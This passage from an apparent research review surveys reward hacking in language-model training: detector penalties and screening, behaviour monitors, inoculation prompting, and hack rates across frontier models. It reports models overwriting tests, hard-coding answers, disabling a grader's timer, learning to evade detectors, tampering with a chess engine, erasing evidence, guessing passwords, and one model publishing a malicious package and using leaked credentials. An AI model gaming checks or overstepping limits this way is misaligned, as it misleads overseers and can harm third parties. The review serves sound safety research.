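A larger penalty also does more damage when the detector wrongly flags an honest solution. GRPO gives each response a single score, so a false alarm penalizes every part of a good solution. Across the 15 runs of each treatment, the detector's accuracy during training correlated with the policy's final coding accuracy, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At equal detector accuracy, screening reduced coding accuracy by 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did.

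Screening can also fail when it removes too many attempts. In one run, the detector flagged more than half the attempts, so few remained in each update. Because correct solutions were rare, the few hacks the detector missed had a large influence, and hacking soon became dominant.

### Do the results hold up with more runs?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a workshop paper on this line of work, added a medical task that gave partial reward for sycophancy. Its best treatments performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. It also warned that detectors are imperfect and that results differ between runs, and the ten-seed experiments confirmed both. Under ordinary penalties from a probe or a judge, most runs on the coding task learned to hack. Final coding accuracy was slightly above the untrained model's with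 the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

How the detectors were prepared probably explains much of the difference from the 2025 results. The earlier probe was trained on examples of this loophole, and the earlier judge's instructions described overwritten tests. The later study trained its standard probe on general examples of deception and did not mention the loophole in the judge's instructions. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs, it again suppressed hacking, though on a somewhat easier set of problems. But a developer who already has examples of a hack can often close the loophole instead. Detectors are most useful against hacks nobody has seen yet, and the evidence that they work on those is weaker.

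Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection, so a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. Two judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, were almost equally accurate on the coding task before training, at 85.7% and 85.2%. After training, the model penalized by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of problems, and the model penalized by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%. Simulated detectors that were right only 70% of the time matched or beat the real probe and judge, because their errors were random and left the model no pattern to learn.

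The strength of the penalty involves a similar compromise. Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. Larger ones worked better, but the strongest penalty, which grew with the probe's score up to twice the value of a correct answer, led to policies that gave only wrong answers in 40% of runs. In another run, which used a very sensitive probe, no hacking appeared, but the share of known hacks that the probe could recognize fell from 89% to 48%.

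Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. Qwen3-4B initially succeeded on 20% of attempts at the standard problems and 49% at an easier set. It learned to hack in every unmonitored run on the standard set, compared with 60% of runs on the easier one, and doubling the length of the easier runs barely changed the result. This may be because honest attempts earn more reward on problems the model can solve more often. For example, with a detector that is wrong 10% of the time and a penalty of 3 points, hacking earns more than an honest attempt only on problems the model solves less than about 20% of the time.

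Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the detectors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and combined probes with screening, which reduced the probe's reliability less than penalties did. In a version of the medical task, the policy earned half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The improved probe lowered hacking by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2, to about the level seen in training without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy.

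The other task was to write short biographies, with a reward that gave too much weight to the number of facts. Untreated policies invented them. The improved judge cut the hack rate by 86.2 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. Even with the judge, much of the benefit of honest training was missing:

| Training | Share of claims supported by the reference text |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
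| Overweighted detail, no detector | 11% |
| Overweighted detail, improved judge | 32% |
| Balanced reward | 49% |

Across all three tasks, Wong and colleagues found no treatment that eliminated hacking without some loss of performance. All these results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning.

### A behaviour monitor in large-scale training

The Qwen team used penalties on a much larger scale to deal with the shortcuts that remained after it hardened its coding environments. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that records an agent's commands, network use, file changes and final code, then compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. For each pattern, the list gives the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. When an attempt matches a pattern, a penalty lowers the reward token by token,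 so some parts of the attempt can be penalized more than others.

The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested it on three variants of SWE-bench. A success counted as clean if the final code passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing. The last column shows the total of clean and flagged successes.

| Benchmark | Clean successes, without → with monitor | Flagged successes, without → with monitor | All successes, without → with monitor |
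|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

With the monitor, successes that used flagged shortcuts almost disappeared, and clean successes rose by about 20 percentage points. The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising during training while a growing share of successes relied on shortcuts, and clean performance dropped sharply late in the run.

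### When the training detector also measures the result

The Qwen team used the same monitor to penalize hacks and to count them, so if the policy succeeded through a shortcut missing from the monitor's list, that success would count as clean. The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% therefore shows that the policy almost stopped using the shortcuts on the list, but it is weaker evidence that hacking fell overall.

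The gain in clean successes would be entirely false only if about a third of the monitored model's clean successes were undetected hacks, assuming the unmonitored model's count is right. That seems unlikely but possible. The count may also understate how many tasks the unmonitored model could solve, because a flagged attempt counts as a failure even if the agent wrote the code itself. Some of the 20-point gain could therefore come from the model dropping unnecessary shortcuts on tasks it could already do.

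As a safeguard, the team kept updating the list between training stages. It sampled recent attempts, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, had an automated reviewer inspect them for new shortcuts, and added the recurring ones. This is much better than a fixed list because it can catch some of the hacks that emerge as the policy changes. But the reviewer is also an AI agent and may miss some shortcuts, and the team adds a shortcut only if it recurs. A test with no network access would be a useful independent check on looked-up solutions. The Qwen team used one for a different set of tasks, in which models had to build whole projects.

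Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) give a direct example of the measurement problem in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They prepared a detector on an early version of a coding model and used it in later training. When they built its score directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, the detector raised no alarms at the end of any run, even though the model had learned to hack in one of them. When they used the detector to lower the reward instead, hacking stayed low with all three seeds.

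Using a different judge to measure the result may not solve the problem. In three of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34% on the same responses. The researchers could measure these declines only because they had the real tests.

Khalifa and colleagues also had an exact check, the arithmetic in their number task. Penalizing detected hacks in the model most prone to hacking brought its hack rate below 20%. Larger penalties worked better, and true performance recovered and continued to improve. Removing the hacked examples from the earlier fine-tuning data worked even better and kept hacking near zero throughout later training.

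*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used less artificial programming tasks and measured cheating with hidden tests and a separate judge. Its detector monitored the internal activity of Qwen3-8B as the model wrote code. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions. Weaker penalties left the share at 30–39%.

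Their detector learned to flag attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded. An agent that deletes one failing test may still fail another, for instance, and a detector trained only on successful hacks would not flag that attempt. Including failed attempts improved detection substantially. It also addresses the weakness in the run_tests() experiment, where hacking got through perfect screening because the detector did not flag overwrites unless they ended in a successful hack.

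The measurements in *HACKTRACE* are more independent than the Qwen team's, but not fully independent, because the detector was trained on labels from the same kind of judge. The prompts also encouraged shortcuts, and one version told the model to pass by any means necessary. Under a neutral prompt, the untrained model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts. The penalties therefore had to overcome an instruction to cheat, which may be easier or harder than stopping a model from discovering a hack on its own.

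## Does permitting hacking during training stop the model from learning it?

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the hack, and removes it when training ends. The developer hopes the model will learn to hack only on request. Unlike penalties and screening, this method needs no detector and does not change the reward.

### Why asking for a hack might help

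Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in 2025, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues. Both used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In the following invented case, some of the examples show cheating.

| Stage | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Write a function that returns the largest number in a list. Test: largest([3, 8, 5]) == 8 | A function that always returns 8 |
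| Inoculated training | The same prompt, plus "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | A function that always returns 8 |
| Use after training | The ordinary prompt | Ideally, a function that finds the largest number |

Fine-tuning changes a model more when the example response is unlikely. If the model gives the cheating function a probability of 0.1%, its loss on that example, −log p, is 6.9 nats. If the added request raises the probability to 50%, the loss is 0.7 nats. Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the cheating less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

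Whatever the model does learn may also stay attached to the request. Wichers and colleagues combine the two effects in a simple formula:

change in hack rate without the request = k · (hack rate in the examples − starting model's hack rate with the request)

Here k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the request. The table assumes that every example is a hack and that the starting model never hacks unless asked.

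| Starting model's hack rate with the request | k | Hack rate without the request after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 0% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 70% | 1 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.2 | 6% |

The formula assumes that training continues until the model fully matches the examples, so in every row the trained model hacks whenever someone asks it to.

Requesting a behavior during training can also stop the model from learning skills the developer wants to keep, so a good inoculation prompt must bring out the hack without bringing out those skills. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. When they requested brevity during training, the model learned hardly any brevity but became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training. When the answers were empathetic and playful, requesting playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably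 because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway.

### Tests on flawed examples

Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings.

| Task | Model | Flaw in the examples | Effect of requesting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Qwen 2 7B | Every solution hard-codes the answer to the visible test | With two of four requests, the model solved more problems than before training |
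| Scoring restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B | Reviews that mention ambiance always have high scores | The best of six requests recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B | The user's proposed answer is always right | Most requests to treat the user as right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B | The replies are persuasive but toxic | Four of five requests lowered harassment |

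Instructions unrelated to the flaw, such as a ban on writing C#, did much worse than inoculation, so the content of the instruction matters. On the Python problems, adding a safety instruction only at test time also did worse.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated three of these tests on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, using a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples without the request. Hard-coding fell from 87–99% to about 5% in all three models. The other results were weaker. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 29.8% to 17.7% in a Qwen model but hardly changed in OLMo, and OLMo's harassment score rose.

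Requests that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, the correlation was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit replies, 0.57 for divisors, and also 0.57 for Python problems, which were tested on a different model, Mixtral. A developer can therefore compare candidate requests before training, with little compute. The pattern did not hold for Qwen 2, an untuned model that didn't follow the requests. None of them made it hack before training, yet some still reduced how much it learned to hack. In the formula, that benefit must have come from a low k.

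Small changes in wording can matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". The developer also has to know about the hack to describe it in the instruction. Preliminary experiments suggested that protection weakens with more training, and the Python runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps.

### Preventing hacks and preventing wider misbehaviour

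Inoculation can reduce hacking itself, or it can stop a model that has learned to hack from misbehaving in other ways. Researchers call the spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to express hostility towards people.

Tan and colleagues first showed that a training prompt can separate two traits that appear together in the data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

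They then fine-tuned models on three data sets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks and unpopular artistic tastes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in all three cases. But the models kept the narrow behaviour even without the prompt, so those trained on reward hacks still hacked. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt described malice rather than the narrow behaviour.

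The wider benefit is the most useful to developers in practice. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, Anthropic found that inoculation can prevent misalignment from reward hacking that arises naturally in training. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer would need to measure general misbehaviour to see this benefit, and the hack rate to detect any hacking that continues.

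### Mixed results in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning examples stay the same whatever the prompt, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes its own responses, so a prompt that requests hacks produces more of them and leaves fewer honest attempts to learn from. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt, which describes the run as meant to find weaknesses in the training environments and includes the line "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". Recontextualization, as Africa and Holmes describe it, instead generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then trains on them under prompts that permit it.

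Khalifa and colleagues had the clearest success with ordinary inoculation. In their number task, the training prompt explained that the model could make the test function always return True. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of attempts during training. When the researchers removed the explanation from the prompt, the models almost never hacked.

They also tried the opposite on Qwen2.5-7B, with two prompts that forbade hacking. The milder one told the model not to edit the test file or the function inside it. The stricter one also banned any trick to get around the arithmetic checks and warned that such attempts would invalidate the solution.

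| Treatment | Hack rate | Problems truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild ban | Below 20% | Settled near 40% |
| Strict ban | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation | Almost zero without the request | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for detected hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Hacks removed from earlier fine-tuning data | Near zero | About 78% |

The bans reduced hacking faster than the penalties did, but the strict ban left the model unable to do the task. Inoculation did better than the strict ban, though it still reduced real performance more than penalties or clean data did.

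Inoculation worked less well on the run_tests() loophole. *Steering RL Training* found that it gave modest protection and reduced coding performance. Results also varied widely between runs, with some models hacking little by the end and others learning the hack almost completely. The prompt that described the loophole gave the most protection but also reduced performance the most.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, repeated the test with the same model and loophole. They measured each trained model under several system prompts. The "programmer" prompt in the table is the one they used for ordinary training.

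| Training method | Hack rate, default prompt | Hack rate, prompt forbidding hacks | Accuracy, programmer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary training | 41.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Inoculation | 23.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 0% | 0% | 44.2% |

Inoculation roughly halved hacking under the default prompt, but the rate had a standard deviation of 17.4 points, and most of the accuracy gain disappeared. Forbidding hacks at test time did not help. After ordinary training, the model hacked more often when hacks were forbidden than under the default prompt, although the difference was within the variation between runs.

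GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, which may explain why the two tasks gave such different results. Suppose that only hacks earn a reward, worth 1 point. If 10% of a group's attempts hack, each hack scores 0.9 points above the average. If 90% hack, each scores only 0.1 above it, and if all of them hack, the group provides no training signal. GRPO also rescales these scores, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. In the number task, the request described the exact exploit and the models used it nearly every time, so there was little left to reinforce. This would account for both the low hack rate afterwards and the poor progress in arithmetic. It would also fit the run_tests() result, in which describing the loophole gave the best protection but had the largest drawback.

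Persona-preserving regularization, Zhao and colleagues' own method, performed much better in this test. It trains the policy under one system prompt and applies a KL penalty only to its responses under the default prompt. The policy can then learn from the task while its default behaviour stays close to the starting model's. Accuracy gains carried over to other prompts, but hacking did not appear even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the policy less likely to try the hack. An ordinary KL penalty of the same strength, 0.05, also prevented hacking but allowed little learning. In theory, the reward from hacking would still outweigh a penalty of that strength, so either penalty might only have delayed hacking beyond the end of training.

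The same study suggests a reason why some training prompts confine a behaviour better than others. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including reward hacking, with 15 system prompts. Behaviour learned under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. It spread less when the prompt had already shifted the model's internal state far from its default before training. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between the size of this shift and how narrowly the behaviour spread was 0.72.

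*Vili Kohonen's Shortform* argues that developers should not use inoculation against reward hacking, because it is better suited to stopping bad behaviour from generalizing. This seems too strong for supervised fine-tuning, where inoculation nearly eliminated unprompted hard-coding. It is more reasonable for reinforcement learning, where penalties and clean data protected performance better than inoculation in the number task, and inoculation was unreliable on the run_tests() loophole.

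### Describing the evaluator instead

Inoculation requests the bad behaviour during training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tell the model how the evaluator will judge each response. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen. They hope the model will have learned how its behaviour should depend on the evaluator and will extend the pattern to this new one.

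Their reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and one-digit addition problems. The model had to decide whether a user's answer was right. If the answer was wrong, correcting it earned 1 point and agreeing with it earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and the label showed its value. If all values of s were equally common, agreeing with wrong answers also earned 1 point on average, so a model without the label would gain nothing on average by correcting the user. A model with the label could learn that correcting the user earned more points whenever s was below 1.

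At test time, the label set s to zero. Models trained with correct labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled ones. Accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels and 51.5% without labels. But in three of the nine runs, training did not overcome the model's original sycophancy. The task was also fairly favourable to the method, because about half the training labels already rewarded honest correction.

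In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant. When given the new label "UNBIASED" at test time, the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 82.0%, though it refused more often. The labels reduced the harm from the slanted data but did not eliminate it. Harris and colleagues did not compare their method directly with inoculation or test it on coding hacks.

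### Does inoculation remove the hack or hide it?

Tan and colleagues found that a behaviour suppressed by inoculation often returns when the training prompt is restored, which means inoculation had not removed it. Other prompts can also bring it back. A short system prompt about the security of the model's code made an inoculated model broadly misaligned again, although the prompt contained no instruction to misbehave.

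*Conditional misalignment* (2026) measured the effect in models that identified as Hitler after fine-tuning. Its inoculation prompt asked for answers that a famous 20th-century person might have given. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler without the prompt, but the rate was 90% with it. Misaligned answers to other questions fell from 11% to 2% with no system prompt, but rose to 13% under some other prompts. In models inoculated with a different prompt, even an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character increased misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that even a negated version of the inoculation prompt often brought the behaviour back.

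Africa and Holmes provide the most direct evidence on hacking. The table shows how often models hard-coded answers on new Python problems. Each rate "with a request" is an average over the original inoculation prompt and four close variations.

| Model | Inoculated, no request | Inoculated, with a request | Untrained, with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |
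| Gemma-4-31B | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |

After training, Qwen and OLMo hacked on request far more often than before, so they had learned the hack and associated it with the request. Qwen's hacking rose by 44 points with the request and by at most 5 without it, which puts k at about 0.1 or less. The clean examples in the training data probably helped keep k low. Before training, Gemma already hacked almost every time someone asked, which is why the comparison with the untrained model matters.

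Some earlier results are less reassuring than they can look. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made models more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour in only two of six cases, but they compared inoculated models with models trained on the same flawed data without inoculation. If both hack equally often on request, the inoculated model has still learned to hack.

Defenders of inoculation can reply that a model that hacks only on request is doing what the user wants. Reward hacking is dangerous mainly because it happens when nobody has asked for it, and inoculation can sharply reduce this unrequested hacking. Africa and Holmes add that hiding a behaviour may be better than deleting it. They compared inoculation with a method that stores what a model learns from flagged examples in separate parameters, then deletes those parameters. On Gemma, deletion cut hard-coding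 on request to 2.4%, but only 32.3% of the model's programs were correct, compared with 67.0% after inoculation. A developer might also want to keep a risky ability, such as knowledge of cyberattacks, for trusted users.

To stop other users from reaching the hidden behaviour, Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with a new token that nobody can type. They first taught the frozen model what the token meant, then used it as the inoculation prompt and removed it before release. Hard-coding under the English request fell to 29.7% in Qwen and 10.4% in OLMo, no higher than in the untrained models, but remained at 73.7% in Gemma. In tests on harmful advice, however, putting the token back restored the hidden behaviour, and an automated search that used the model's weights found other prompts that partly restored it in Gemma and OLMo.

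The defence is convincing when someone deliberately asks for a hack, but much weaker when a harmless prompt triggers one by accident. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, which is to train the model further so that it responds the same way when the inoculation prompt is restored as it does without it. Developers can also search for accidental triggers before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour the closer the model's internal state is to the one the inoculation prompt produces, so developers could test the closest prompts first.

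## Did reward hacking grow despite these remedies, and why?

Reward hacking grew in some ways but not all. When researchers gave the same test to successive models, hack rates sometimes rose up to 2025, but fell in most comparisons from 2026. New kinds of hack also appeared, the worst cases became more serious, and developers used models in many more settings where hacking is possible.

### Hack rates on the same test

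Much of the evidence that reward hacking grew comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer the grader had already computed, and disabled a function the grader needed to time it.

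o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suspects that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different. METR's impression was that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured the frequency across models.

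*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested eight models on coding tasks whose unit tests had been altered to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The models were told to put the instructions first and leave the tests alone. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. More capable models generally cheated more, but among the Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

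Three sources from 2026 compare later models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games, such as a hidden file with the answer or a bug in the game's code. Software recorded every use of a shortcut, so no judge had to decide what counted as a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on impossible coding and computer-use tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often models cheated successfully during training by obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials.

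| Test | Hack rates of successive models |
|---|---|
| Games with planted shortcuts | o3 16.0%, GPT-5-codex 23.3%, GPT-5.4 8.5% |
| Impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.6 45.0%, Mythos Preview 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6 37.5%, Mythos Preview 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6 24.0%, Mythos Preview 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6 31.6%, Mythos Preview 3.8% |
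| Rewarded cheating in coding environments during training | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 0.12–0.44%, Mythos 5.1 about 0.06% |

Each of these comparisons ends with a drop in reward hacking, but none is conclusive. The game results come from few attempts, with only about 25 sessions per model for the planted bugs. The improvement was also uneven. From GPT-5-codex to GPT-5.4, the rate of reading the hidden answer fell from 23.6% to zero, but the rate of exploiting a bug fell only from 40% to 28%. Anthropic tested its own models. It also trained each one on a different mix of environments, which could explain some of the difference in the last row.

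Rewarded cheating is also much rarer than attempted cheating. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20 to 28% of episodes for every model, with Mythos 5.1 having the lowest rate. The very low figures for rewarded cheating are therefore due in large part to environments that withheld the reward, and they don't mean that the models had stopped trying to cheat.

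Rates from different tests can't be combined into a trend. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four models from 2026 on several tests. All four cheated on 78 to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks but on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks. The paper's own test put the reference solution and the grader's tests in a folder the models could open, next to a note describing what the files were for. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on that test and least often on *ImpossibleBench*.

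Two runs of *ImpossibleBench* are comparable only if their prompts and tools match, because changes in the prompt alone moved GPT-5's cheating rate between 92% and 1% on another part of the benchmark. The difference between the 78 to 100% and GPT-5's 54 to 76% therefore does not by itself show that cheating increased.

### Variety, seriousness and opportunity

A model can hack less often while finding new ways to do it. *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes two hacks Anthropic had not seen in earlier models. The model moved a computation outside the part of the program the grader timed, and it trained on a leaked test set. Its overall hack rates were still lower than its predecessors' when the prompt discouraged hacking.

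The post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects many examples from earlier models. In one, researchers asked models to beat a powerful chess program, and o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy version or rewrote the position on the board. Such collections show that these methods exist, but not how fast their variety is growing, because people find more kinds of hack when they look harder.

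The seriousness of reward hacking is just as hard to measure. In 2025 METR considered the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because o3 openly described what it was doing and its broken programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR's later tests of companies' internal models included a more worrying case. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its result.

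The most harmful cases are related to reward hacking but don't quite fit the definition. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The prompts told the models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

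Anthropic blames biased reasoning about whether the internet was real and reckless pursuit of the task. Reward hacking shows the same disregard for what the designers would accept, although here the task itself was an attack. The incidents were extremely rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The worst recorded behaviour had become more serious by 2026, although the newer models took severely harmful actions less often in this simulation.

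The clearest growth is in the number of places where hacking can occur. A model that controls a computer through its screen has far more ways to cheat than one that only writes an answer. If a developer blocks the terminal, the model may still be able to run code through the browser's console. Anthropic audited the computer-use environments in its training mix and found that about half either rewarded hacking or had loopholes the model could exploit.

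Anthropic's measured rates of credential misuse depended on which environments it tested. In a fixed set of older environments, its classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. Over the full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.43%. That rate includes attempts the model abandoned, but a developer who tested only the older environments would have seen no problem.

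The number of rewarded hacks can also rise while their rate falls. If a developer cuts rewarded cheating from 0.44% of episodes to 0.06% but runs eight times as many episodes, training will reinforce slightly more hacks than before.

Longer tasks also give models more opportunities to hack. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build whole programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. *SpecBench* measured hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. In one extreme case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

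Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Further revision didn't reliably close the gap. In several settings the gap widened as the agents kept revising their programs, because they could fix one visible test at a time without repairing the underlying design.

Long sessions also let a model learn from its own hacks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the hidden answer file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

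### The move from reward models to verifiers

Researchers designed most of the early remedies for errors in reward models, which were no longer the main problem once developers moved to RLVR and agent tasks. Averaging five reward models doesn't stop an agent from editing its tests, and flattening high scores has no effect when every pass earns the same single point. Many developers also dropped the KL penalty as they made this move.

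METR's findings fit this explanation. METR thinks its test environments are more like those where developers train models to get high scores than those where they train models to follow instructions. A model that learned to cheat while being trained for high scores could therefore also cheat in METR's tests.

*ImpossibleBench* offers a rough comparison of two OpenAI models on tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, cheated so rarely that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 examples to classify. The reasoning model o3 cheated on 49% of the tasks. But o3 is also more capable, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its training from the effect of its ability.

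Anthropic's system card more directly describes how a flawed environment can teach a bad habit. Some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without providing a password, so training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a test from environments that had not shown this problem in training. Every production model tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in about 20% of its runs. Anthropic concludes that the behaviour had generalized. That is plausible, but because every model tried to guess, the test can't show how much of the behaviour came from this flaw.

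The move to verifiable rewards (RLVR) also can't explain all reward hacking, because the strongest open reward models still favoured confident and sycophantic answers in 2026. RLVR added new kinds of hacking to those already present in RLHF.

### More capable policies

The idea that stronger policies hack more is older than RLVR. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different abilities on flawed rewards in simulations that included traffic control, a video game and diabetes treatment. More capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the policy passed a certain level of ability.

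In one of their traffic simulations, cars joined a motorway from a side road. The designers wanted shorter journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled into the traffic. A larger one learned to stop those cars on the side road, which kept the motorway fast but made the average journey much longer. Testing only the smaller networks would have made the reward look safe.

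Anthropic searched its computer-use environments for loopholes before training a new language model, but the older, weaker models it used for the search couldn't find some of the hacks the new model later discovered. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods. Giving the weaker models more computation and better prompts has since helped them find more of these hacks. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

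Rajan's results are consistent with this, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack far more coding tasks than Sonnet 4. But Rajan asked the models to find exploits, so the tests measured ability. A deployed model's hack rate also depends on how often it can't solve a task without a hack and how likely it is to use one.

These factors can have opposite effects on how often a model hacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a model hacks only if it can't solve the task honestly, finds a hack and is willing to use it, and that every model is willing half the time.

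| Model | Can't solve the task honestly | Can find a hack | Hack rate on ordinary tasks | Hack rate on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 4.5% | 45% |

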